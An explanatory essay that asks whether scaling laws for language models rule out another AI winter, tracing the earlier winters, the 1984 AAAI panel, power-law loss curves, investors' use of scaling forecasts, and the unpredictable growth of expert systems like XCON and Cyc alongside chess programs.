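# Do predictable scaling laws rule out another AI winter?

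## What are an AI winter and a scaling law?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. The usual count is two, which the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates from the mid-1970s to 1980 and from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Senator writes that during an AI winter, research money dries up, companies shut down their pilot projects, and scientists write "decision support" or "optimization" instead of "AI" in their grant proposals.

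A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Some people use scaling laws to argue that the present boom won't end in an AI winter. In their view, earlier booms collapsed because nobody could tell how far the methods of the day would go. Today's methods improve along measured curves, they argue, so investors would see a slowdown in advance and have no reason to panic.

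Even the count of two winters is disputed. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh looked for signs of a slump in the 1970s and found growth. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so these figures cannot show that funding held up, but they do show that interest and funding can move in different directions. Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories that relied on American military money may have suffered, and people from those laboratories later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, he calls the collapse of the late 1980s the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades, at least in the United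 States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" was first recorded at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Companies were then rushing to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists, and the conference had begun to feel like a trade show. One panel discussed whether the boom could end badly, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces what the speakers said.

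Drew McDermott of Yale University opened by describing a worst case, which he thought unlikely. In five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would have collapsed because its self-driving vehicles could not drive. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would have led nowhere, start-ups would have failed, and big firms such as Texas Instruments would have lost interest. The backlash would be so strong that nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people were already calling this scenario the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

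A popular retelling attributes the warning to two other panellists, Roger Schank of Yale and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. In that version, they described a chain reaction in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends, but neither man said this in the transcript. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about large companies, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. He feared that the groups would deliver less than the companies expected, and that the companies' presidents would then complain about AI to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of DARPA's staff.

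John McDermott doubted that disappointment would cost the field its funding. He considered four mistakes buyers might make: expecting too much of the systems, thinking a day's tutorial was enough to build one, assuming every project would succeed, and supposing a finished system would never err. He expected buyers to end up better informed in each case, and saw no clear path from there to a cut in research budgets. An audience member objected that companies which trained their people from a book and a tutorial did have high hopes, and that these hopes could well affect funding. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, predicted many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but thought government funding would hold steady or grow.

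The worst case happened roughly when predicted. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing research towards fast numerical calculation, while the market for expert systems collapsed. The optimists on the panel were wrong about the outcome. It is harder to say whether Schank was right about the cause, because general budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed.

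### Stall, surprise and loss of funding

The term "AI winter" combines three events that can happen separately. The first is that AI systems stop improving or improve much more slowly. The second is that funders get less than they expected. The third is that funders withdraw their money.

An AI project can stall, fall short of its forecast or lose its funding without the other two happening. Suppose a ministry pays for a speech recogniser that engineers predict will get 90 per cent of words right after three years and improve no further. If this happens, progress has stalled as predicted, and the ministry may well keep paying because a recogniser that good is useful. If accuracy is only 80 per cent after three years but still climbing, the project has missed its forecast without stalling, and the ministry may still keep paying. Finally, a new government could cancel the programme to save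 money even if the system reached 90 per cent on time and was expected to keep improving.

Real cases are messier, but funding and technical progress can diverge in them too. Speech recognition at DARPA progressed well in the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, while the agency scaled back the wider programme. Cyc, a project that began in 1983, aimed to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that goal, but it moved to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules.

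Funding has also changed for reasons that had little to do with results. In 1973 the US Congress, uneasy about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War, barred DARPA's predecessor from funding research without a direct military use. The Lighthill report, a British review that many accounts blame for the AI winter of the 1970s, appeared the same year. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Britain's Science Research Council already wanted to withdraw funding from one laboratory in Edinburgh and commissioned the report specifically to justify doing so.

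The only direct effect of a reliable forecast of progress is to make a stall less surprising. It cannot prevent one. Whether people would keep funding AI if they saw a stall coming depends on how they react to the forecast, and there is no simple answer in the history above.

### Training a language model

The scaling laws discussed here describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, and large models have many billions. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token.

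Training begins with pretraining, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes as a loop. Developers first set the model's parameters to random values. They then feed in a sequence of text, and at each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token based on the tokens before it. They compute the loss, a score for how badly the model predicted the actual text. A procedure called backpropagation works out which way to shift each parameter to make that text slightly more probable. The loop then repeats on more text, through trillions of tokens for large models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this one process as the source of the intelligence in modern AI and thinks the field's many other techniques mostly harness it.

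Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 120 billion billion operations.

The best-known scaling laws predict the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To calculate the loss, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. The table shows this calculation with invented probabilities for an earlier and a later version of a model, counting each word as one token.

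| Next word | Earlier version: probability | Negative log | Later version: probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **2.65** | | **2.30** |

The later version improves on only one word, "chocolate", giving it four times the probability, which lowers the loss from 2.65 to 2.30. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a large amount if the model gave it a probability near 0. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is about 14 for the earlier version and 10 for the later. This means the earlier version's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a random pick from 14 equally likely words.

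Greene points out that if this number is calculated with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, its total over a text is the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to store the text, given the model's predictions. The four words take about 15.3 bits with the earlier version and 13.3 with the later. This is why Pachocki can speak of training a "compressor" and mean training a predictor.

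Developers measure loss on text that they have kept out of the training data, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. On such text the loss never reaches zero, however long the training, because language is partly unpredictable. Someone who has written "I really like" may go on with "chocolate", "coffee" or "rainy Sundays".

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training rewards success. For instance, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Raschka's view is roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later training lets it access that knowledge. Developers can also use more computation after training, called inference compute, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers.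 Progress in these later stages is measured by tasks solved rather than loss on text, so a curve fitted to one measure does not automatically hold for the other.

### Power laws

When researchers train a series of ever larger models and plot loss against compute, the points tend to lie along a curve called a power law. In its simplest form it reads

$$y = a\,x^{-b}$$

where $x$ is the compute, $y$ is the part of the loss that training can still remove, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. The defining property is that multiplying $x$ by some factor always multiplies $y$ by the same other factor, wherever on the curve one starts.

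If $b = 0.1$, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, and the removable loss is 1.00 at one unit of compute, it falls to 0.79 at ten units, 0.63 at a hundred and 0.50 at a thousand. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by about a fifth, but the absolute gain shrinks (0.21, then 0.16, then 0.13) while the extra compute needed grows from 9 units to 90 to 900. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, and their appearance is not a sign that it has failed.

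On ordinary graph paper this curve drops steeply and then runs nearly flat, so that a reader could easily take it for a plateau. It looks quite different when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of equal amounts. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives

$$\log y = \log a - b \log x$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-b$. Every tenfold step to the right lowers the line by the same distance.

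Developers planning an expensive model can fit the line to a few small, cheap training runs and extend it to predict the loss of a run that costs a thousand times more. But the equation summarises measurements without explaining them, so extending it assumes that whatever produced the pattern at small scale will continue to do so at large scale. The total loss also includes error that no training can remove, and unless researchers estimate and subtract that error, the line flattens as the loss approaches it. Some measured curves also consist of several straight stretches with bends between them, and points from one stretch alone may not show where the next bend lies.

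## How does the argument against another winter run, and who makes it?

The argument begins with measurements of neural networks and ends with a prediction about investors. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Developers can measure how a model's loss falls as they add compute and data.
2. The measured curve continues past the models that already exist, so a coming stall would show early, in small and cheap training runs.
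3. A lower loss brings greater ability on tasks that people care about.
4. Investors can therefore work out roughly what the next, larger model will be worth, and pay accordingly.
5. Investors who know their odds do not panic, so funding does not collapse.

Suppose a company is considering a $100 million training run. It first trains a dozen small models for a total of $1 million, plots their loss against compute and extends the line. If the largest of the small models already miss the line, the company can call off the big run, having spent 1 per cent of its cost. If they stay on the line, the company knows roughly what loss to expect. It can then use what customers paid for earlier models to give investors an estimate of what the new one might earn. Supporters of the argument think nobody could have done this for the AI systems of the 1980s, which were built from hand-written rules.

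However, investors can know what a model will cost and still decide not to pay for it. If a reliable curve shows that $10 billion will buy an improvement customers would hardly notice, investors have a reason to stop paying. Premise 5 therefore requires that the predicted returns either stay good or worsen so gradually that investors trim their spending instead of all leaving at once.

### Three strengths of conclusion

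The strong conclusion, that there will be no AI winter, requires all five premises. It also requires funding to be safe from events that scaling curves don't predict. For instance, the limits that the US Congress set on military research funding during the Vietnam War had little to do with results, and even a perfect forecast of AI's progress would probably not have prevented them.

A weaker conclusion is that no stall will come as a surprise. This requires only premises 1 to 3 and no assumption about investors. (Premises 1 and 2 are enough for a stall in the loss alone, but customers don't pay for a lower loss.) A winter could still happen if this conclusion is true, because investors who can see that progress will stop in three years may well leave now, in which case foresight only makes funding fall sooner.

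The weak conclusion is that any downturn will be short. Someone who holds it can give up premise 5 and admit that investors may panic. On this view, the curve still holds during the panic, so developers can still show what ten times more compute would achieve, and eventually somebody pays for it. This requires premises 1 to 3, and premise 4 must be true of a few investors. The argument is much weaker if the downturn began because the curve itself flattened, since the measurements would then give investors a reason to stay away. Recovery would then have to wait for a better method or cheaper compute.

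The five premises are a reconstruction. Most writers who contributed to the argument hold only some of them, and only Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes close to holding all five.

### What more compute buys

The oldest contribution comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat the alternatives by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers had worked as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, so the only way to improve a system was to build in more human knowledge.

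This lends some support to premise 3, but Sutton generalises from history and fits no curve. His generalisation indicates which kind of method wins over decades, but it doesn't help an investor predict what next year's budget will buy. It better supports the weak conclusion, because a training run that nobody can afford in a bad year becomes affordable later if compute keeps getting cheaper.

The essayist Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, added the curves. The occasion was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Branwen had expected returns to start falling away at around 100 billion parameters. They did not, and he used a formula fitted to OpenAI's results to look further ahead:

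$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 86 billion billion operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times more compute, the formula gives 1.24, or 28 per cent less. The formula cannot hold forever because it has no term for the error that no training can remove. Branwen acknowledged that returns might diminish more sharply beyond about a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

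He then asked what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do. He answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did. Branwen still found what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis increasingly plausible. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger networks. So he accepted premise 3 in a general form, that lower loss brings more ability of some kind. But he admitted that he could not say which abilities would appear or when, and an investor needs to know that to price the next model.

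Branwen also described OpenAI's strategy as a "virtuous cycle" in which powerful abilities bring in funding, which pays for more compute, which produces more abilities. Investors in this cycle respond to impressive results and need no forecast, so the mechanism differs from premises 4 and 5. It is also more fragile, because a single unimpressive model could interrupt it. He presented the strategy as a bet by one company, and left open whether progress in the 2020s would accelerate or level off.

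### Predictability and the risk of investing

Researchers at Anthropic, a company that trains large language models, explicitly linked scaling laws to investment. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investment. The funder of an ordinary speculative project pays an open-ended amount for an uncertain return. A scaling law lets the funder know the cost in advance and roughly predict the return, which makes the spending easier to justify inside a large institution.

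They attached a condition, which is that somebody must find an economically valuable result that improves smoothly along with the loss. To show how this might work, they tested language models as film recommenders, using a public set of a million ratings by about 6,000 people. The researchers gave each model a person's age, gender, occupation and earlier ratings, and had it predict how many stars out of five that person would give another film. They scored the models by root mean square error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss, in stars:

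| Method | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Recommending by overall popularity | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

The error fell smoothly as the models grew, so Ganguli and colleagues extended the trend to estimate how large a language model would have to be to match the best specialised system. They arrived at 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times the size of GPT-3. They concluded that nobody was likely to use language models commercially in this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the cost even then.

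Premise 4 applies here, and the curve was a reason not to spend the money. Ganguli and colleagues point out that another experiment, for instance with a model trained specifically for the task, could have justified the expense. They claim that scaling laws make investment decisions better informed, but many of those decisions could still be not to invest. They also limit premise 3 to averages, since a particular ability can appear suddenly even when the loss has fallen smoothly. They expected companies to build and release more large models for profit, science and prestige, which is a much weaker claim than that funding cannot collapse.

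Their account of how developers use the curves also complicates the early warning in premise 2. When a larger model does no better than a smaller one, developers first look for a bug, such as poor data or a loss of numerical precision. This is sensible because bugs are common in big training runs, but it means a real stall would at first look like an engineering problem. A company might spend some months trying to fix it before telling anyone that the curve had bent.

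Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar account of why companies liked scaling. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, he called pretraining "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Companies knew they would get something from adding data and compute, whereas funding research meant telling researchers to come up with something, with no such assurance.

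But Sutskever put this in the past, dating the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025. He said that pretraining would eventually run out of data, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he agreed it would make a difference. On this view, premises 1 and 4 were true of pretraining for about five years but give investors little guidance about what comes next. Sutskever has an interest in this view because his company is selling a different approach.

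His company is also a small piece of evidence against the argument. He said it had raised $3 billion, and when Patel asked how it would make money, he replied that it was concentrating on research for now and that the answer would reveal itself. Its investors had no curve from which to predict returns, so although predictable returns may help to attract money, people evidently also fund research without them.

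### Altman's three observations

In his essay *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman (2025) goes almost the whole way from the curves to continued investment. His observations concern the economics of AI:

- The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. One can apparently spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains".
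- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use. Altman's example is the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.
- The social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially", that is, faster than by a constant factor per step. Altman infers that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

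The first observation covers premises 1 to 3 because it replaces the loss in the scaling laws with intelligence. Loss does fall roughly with the logarithm of compute. In the formula that Branwen used, three successive tenfold increases in compute beyond GPT-3 lower the loss by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15, which are nearly equal steps. The formula does not show whether equal drops in loss are equal gains in intelligence.

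If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each further step takes ten times the resources of the one before. The case for investing then depends on the third observation. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, with spending and value in the same unit.

| Spending | Step of intelligence | Value if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value if the steps multiply it by 5, 10, 20 and 40 |
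|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 625 | 40,000 |

With a constant factor of 5, value grows exponentially but still falls further behind spending. With a growing factor, value ends up at four times the spending, but investors first have to pay 10 for something worth 5 and then 100 for something worth 50. If super-exponential growth continues, value eventually overtakes cost, but the next step may still lose money, and a funder may run out of money or patience before value catches up. Altman gives no measurements for this observation, although his conclusion about investment depends on it more than on the other two.

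Falling prices bring in customers, and cheaper methods may lower the cost of the next step. But they also mean a company that has spent heavily on a model may be able to charge only a tenth as much for the same ability a year later, so it has to earn its money back quickly.

Altman linked compute to money again later that year. In June 2025 he wrote that the value AI creates had set off a "flywheel" of ever more infrastructure, and in September that increasing compute was "the literal key to increasing revenue". In the same September post, he wanted OpenAI to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and promised to explain the financing later. He was therefore describing investors' reasons for investing while asking them for money. Even so, "in the near future" is a cautious phrase, and weaker than the conclusion that no winter will come.

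### Scaling laws as guidance for investors

Some evidence suggests that investors pay attention to scaling curves. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as useful guidance, and that the laws inform major investment decisions. They attribute this to the pattern's consistency over a millionfold range of model sizes. They do not name the investors or say how much the curves influence decisions compared with factors such as revenue or fear of a competitor.

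Bengio and colleagues add that the laws may break down with more compute or data than has been used so far, which limits premise 2. They also note that the laws predict technical measures, so usefulness and profit need not rise smoothly with compute. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvement was in line with the scaling laws. Premises 1 and 2 held in that case.

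They also describe a danger that the five premises don't cover. When they wrote, the largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute, and they expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If this spending doesn't bring in revenue, companies may cut it sharply. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, and without that growth, progress would depend much more on better methods. So a loss of funding can cause a stall in progress as well as result from one. The scaling law might remain accurate throughout, since it relates compute to loss and doesn't predict how much compute companies will buy.

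The same report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. In one, progress stalls for reasons that could include diminishing returns from larger training runs and a significant drop in AI investment. The OECD considers all four plausible, from this stall to systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work.

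### Earlier forecasts of failure

People have been predicting the end of the deep learning boom for most of its history. Branwen recalls that in 2014, 2015 and 2016 eminent researchers routinely warned that hype might set off an AI winter and that brute force could not work. He says they were wrong, which is true of the years that followed, and complains that they made no numerical predictions anyone could check. Their record is a reason to distrust vague warnings, but it does little to support premise 5. Funding kept growing while the methods were improving, and the argument against a winter has to hold when the methods stop improving.

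A sceptic made a more specific forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay written after GPT-3. The essay sets out the enthusiasts' argument in steps, from the claim that loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data to the conclusion that human-level AI will follow. That argument was not about funding. The sceptic predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning. This has turned out badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. But those systems owed much to later training and inference compute, so the sceptic's mistake does not prove that lower loss alone would have been enough.

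In his interview with Patel, Sutskever predicted a technical stall, but not necessarily a winter. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought it would take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person. When Patel asked what a stall would look like, Sutskever said the companies might still make "a stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits, because they would have to work hard to stand out from one another. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

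He gave no date for the petering out, so the forecast is hard to check. If he is right about revenue, AI companies could survive a stall by selling products that already work, whether or not anyone had predicted it from a scaling curve. Without profits, though, they would still need outside investors to pay for larger models.

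## Why were the limits of hand-built expert systems hard to foresee?

People who argue against another AI winter say nobody in the 1980s could have predicted how far expert systems would go. The engineers' own papers mostly support this. However, some researchers did publish numerical forecasts, which failed, so having a forecast cannot by itself distinguish scaling laws from the methods of the 1980s.

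Knowledge engineering meant building an AI system by writing down experts' knowledge as explicit rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that these systems relied mostly on ready-made tactics. Programs that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that they were too slow for large practical problems. An expert system therefore had little to fall back on when its rules did not cover a case.

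### How a rule-based system works

One of the best-documented examples is R1, later known as XCON. John McDermott, who spoke on the 1984 panel, developed it at Carnegie Mellon University for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, so most orders were unique. Somebody had to check that the parts in each order would work together and decide where each part should go. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that Digital had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed.

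R1 had a store of if-then rules and a working memory, which described the order and the layout so far. On each cycle, the program compared all its rules with the working memory, picked one whose conditions held, and carried out its action. This changed the working memory, so different rules applied on the next cycle. If a general rule and a more specific one both applied, the program chose the specific one. One of the early rules, put into plain words, was roughly this:

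- **If** the current task is to fit circuit boards into a box, and the next board is one that connects terminals, and it has no panel space yet, and a row of slots of the right type has enough room for it,
- **then** switch to the task of checking the panel space for that board.

McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that the program built a single acceptable layout instead of exploring several. A faster computer therefore only produced the same layout sooner. In late 1980 an average order took about 15 minutes of computing time, and Digital was working on software to cut this to about a minute and a half. That speedup would not have corrected any mistakes. To make R1 more accurate, people had to improve its rules or its descriptions of components.

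### Why more rules gave no measured curve

The first version of R1 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, and he was surprised to find that special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

McDermott's guess was too low because the experts could not list everything they knew. When he showed them a layout, they would point out a fault, and the conversation would bring up several rules that nobody had mentioned. For two parts of the task, the experts swore they had told him everything, but they had not, so he could not tell how much knowledge was missing until he found it.

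The table combines McDermott's figures with later ones from *R1 And Beyond* (Stephen Polit of Digital, 1984) and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Handles many special cases |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten, with some new abilities |
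| December 1980 | 850 | Handles further tasks and a second VAX model |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

A graph of R1's accuracy against its number of rules would have been of little use for forecasting. The 1980 rewrite removed a third of the rules, yet the program could do more afterwards. Its task also kept growing. Of the 350 rules R1 gained in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps in its existing knowledge. The rest gave it new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room.

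Some of these demands came as a complete surprise. R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But the factories normally assembled what they could of an incomplete order while they asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use R1's layouts for those orders.

Testing did not reliably predict R1's performance either. In late 1979, six experts checked its layouts for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at Digital then expected that it would soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right. But between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. Roughly two-fifths of the problems were input errors or misunderstandings by the staff, so R1's own errors affected about a quarter of orders, close to the rate the experts had found before the fixes. The comparison is rough because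 orders had become more complex since then. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

Early experience also gave little indication of how hard upkeep would become. In 1981 McDermott reported that R1 had gained major new abilities with almost no change to its existing rules. By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly hard to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language. If half of 6,200 rules changed every year, Digital's staff were revising about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program had contained in September 1979. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the most serious drawback of R1's rules.

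A later XCON rule, which the University of Auckland reproduces, suggests why the work grew. The rule helps decide whether a disk drive can go into a cabinet, and it applies only if the computer is not one of five named VAX models. Whenever Digital released a new model, somebody would have had to check whether it belonged on lists like this one.

Digital's engineers foresaw some of these limits. McDermott warned in 1981 that R1 would always make mistakes, and that some of its supporters had not understood this. Polit wrote that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. But neither had a curve to estimate how large that cost would become.

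### Cyc's forecasts

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University sketched a curve of a program's performance against the amount of knowledge it contained. They expected each new piece of knowledge to bring a growing benefit until the program was competent, and a shrinking one after that. For many practical tasks, they thought 50 to 1,000 rules would be enough for competence, and the same number again would take the program much of the way to full expertise. XCON already had 6,200 rules that year, but this does not refute them, because its task was much wider than the original R1's. Their curve had no measured points that anyone could have checked.

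Lenat and Feigenbaum's forecast for Cyc was more ambitious. They thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, for instance, might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. The Cyc team therefore set out to write common-sense facts by hand, such as that water flows downhill. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that this first phase would take under a million frames (structured entries, roughly one per concept), about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. The system would then learn by reading, which would take perhaps another decade and give it a human breadth of knowledge. After that, it would have to make discoveries of its own.

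They supported the figure of a million with three estimates:

- An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames per article, gives 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project planned one frame for each of 200,000 words, in each of a few languages.
- The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested that people store four long-term memories an hour until adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum counted between birth and age 21, that makes 800,000.

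These estimates agree well, but they all concern how much a person knows. The forecast depended on how much a program must contain before it can learn from text, which the estimates don't show.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also sketched curves of how quickly a system could gain knowledge by hand-coding, by reading and by discovery, depending on how much it already had. They said that only building the system would show the curves' true shape. In their view, every existing program contained so little knowledge that its learning curve was still practically flat. This made the theory very hard to test early, because a small Cyc that learned nothing could have been either a failure or a system still below the knowledge threshold. A power law is easier to test because it predicts a measurable gain from every increase in scale, including small ones.

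Two years later, in *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) predicted that Cyc would grow from about half a million entries to 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected that letting the system learn mostly on its own would take less work than entering knowledge by hand. He jokingly set the date at September 1, 1994, by his count ten years after the project started. He also reported that each new fact was taking less work to enter, which was encouraging but did not show that Cyc was getting closer to learning by itself.

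The switch to self-directed learning did not come on time. In November 1995, Lenat reported in *CYC* that the project had used about 100 person-years, and that its staff had written roughly a million axioms (general statements about the world) by hand and the system had inferred millions more. He wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point", and he had high hopes for the next ten years. He called the exact number of axioms a red herring, since one general statement about professions could replace a million specific ones like "doctors are rarely plumbers". This is a fair point about design, but it also means that the number of axioms was a poor measure of how close Cyc was to the switch.

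Lenat's project had used only half of the 200 person-years in the 1987 forecast, so the missed date alone does not prove that the estimate of effort was wrong. The later history is stronger evidence against the forecast, because even 30 million rules were not enough. Rules and frames are different units, but the system was very large by any count.

Cyc therefore had published curves, a budget and a date, but none of them indicated that it would fail. A real test would have been to measure how much Cyc learned from the same set of texts at, say, 10,000 and 100,000 entries, use the results to predict its score at a million, and then check the prediction. The three papers report no such test. The argument against a winter needs this kind of evidence for its second premise, that the curve continues past existing models, and a curve drawn without measurements doesn't provide it.

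### Chess programs through the winter

In computer chess, by contrast, someone did measure the returns. Some programmers were trying to make computers recognise patterns and form strategies as people do, but Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine that examined as many positions as possible. By 1980, Belle could examine 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

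Thompson had Belle play matches of 20 games against a copy of itself that looked one ply further ahead, a ply being one move by one side. The version that looked three plies ahead won only 4 of the 20 points against the version that looked four plies ahead. Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, and the usual formula for converting a match result into a difference in rating is

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

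where $s$ is the stronger side's share of the points. The deeper version scored 16 out of 20, so $s$ is 0.8 and the difference is about 240 points. In the next match, between four plies and five, the deeper version scored 14.5 points, which is a difference of only about 170. Twenty games are too few to tell whether this drop was real, since chance alone could account for it. Thompson therefore ran a larger experiment that paired all the depths from four to nine plies. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* page lists his publications on Belle and playing strength from 1982 and 1983.

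He found that each extra ply added about 250 rating points at first, but less once the program's rating passed about 2,000. Each extra ply multiplied the computation by about 5.5, so 250 points per ply is roughly 100 points for each doubling of speed. Like a scaling law, this result relates performance to multiples of compute, and the measurements also showed where the gains began to shrink.

However, the figures held only for that kind of program. In a later forum discussion, also titled *Computer Chess Strength* like Thompson's 1982 paper, one participant put the gain from an extra ply closer to 50 points. Newer programs search more selectively, so an extra ply takes much less computation but also adds less strength. Applying Thompson's figure per ply to these programs would have greatly overestimated the gain.

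Chess programs kept improving through the AI winter. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a home chess computer rated 1,631 in 1984. It places IBM's Deep Blue at about 2,900 in 1997, a rough estimate based on its narrow win over world champion Garry Kasparov, who was rated 2,860. These were very different machines, so the gap overstates how much chess programs themselves improved. But by 2005 a program running on an ordinary processor had surpassed the best human players.

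This suggests that a field with measurable returns can keep making progress while funding for AI in general falls. It is weak evidence that the measurements sustained the field, because chess had other advantages. Belle cost $17,000, so such work could continue on a tiny fraction of the budget for a large language model. Chess programmers also benefited from faster chips that the rest of the computer industry was paying for. And a chess rating, unlike a language model's loss, directly measures what people want from the program.

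A proper comparison would include other fields with measured returns, especially any that lost their funding anyway, and projects like Cyc that survived without those measurements.

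## How accurately do scaling laws predict a model's loss?

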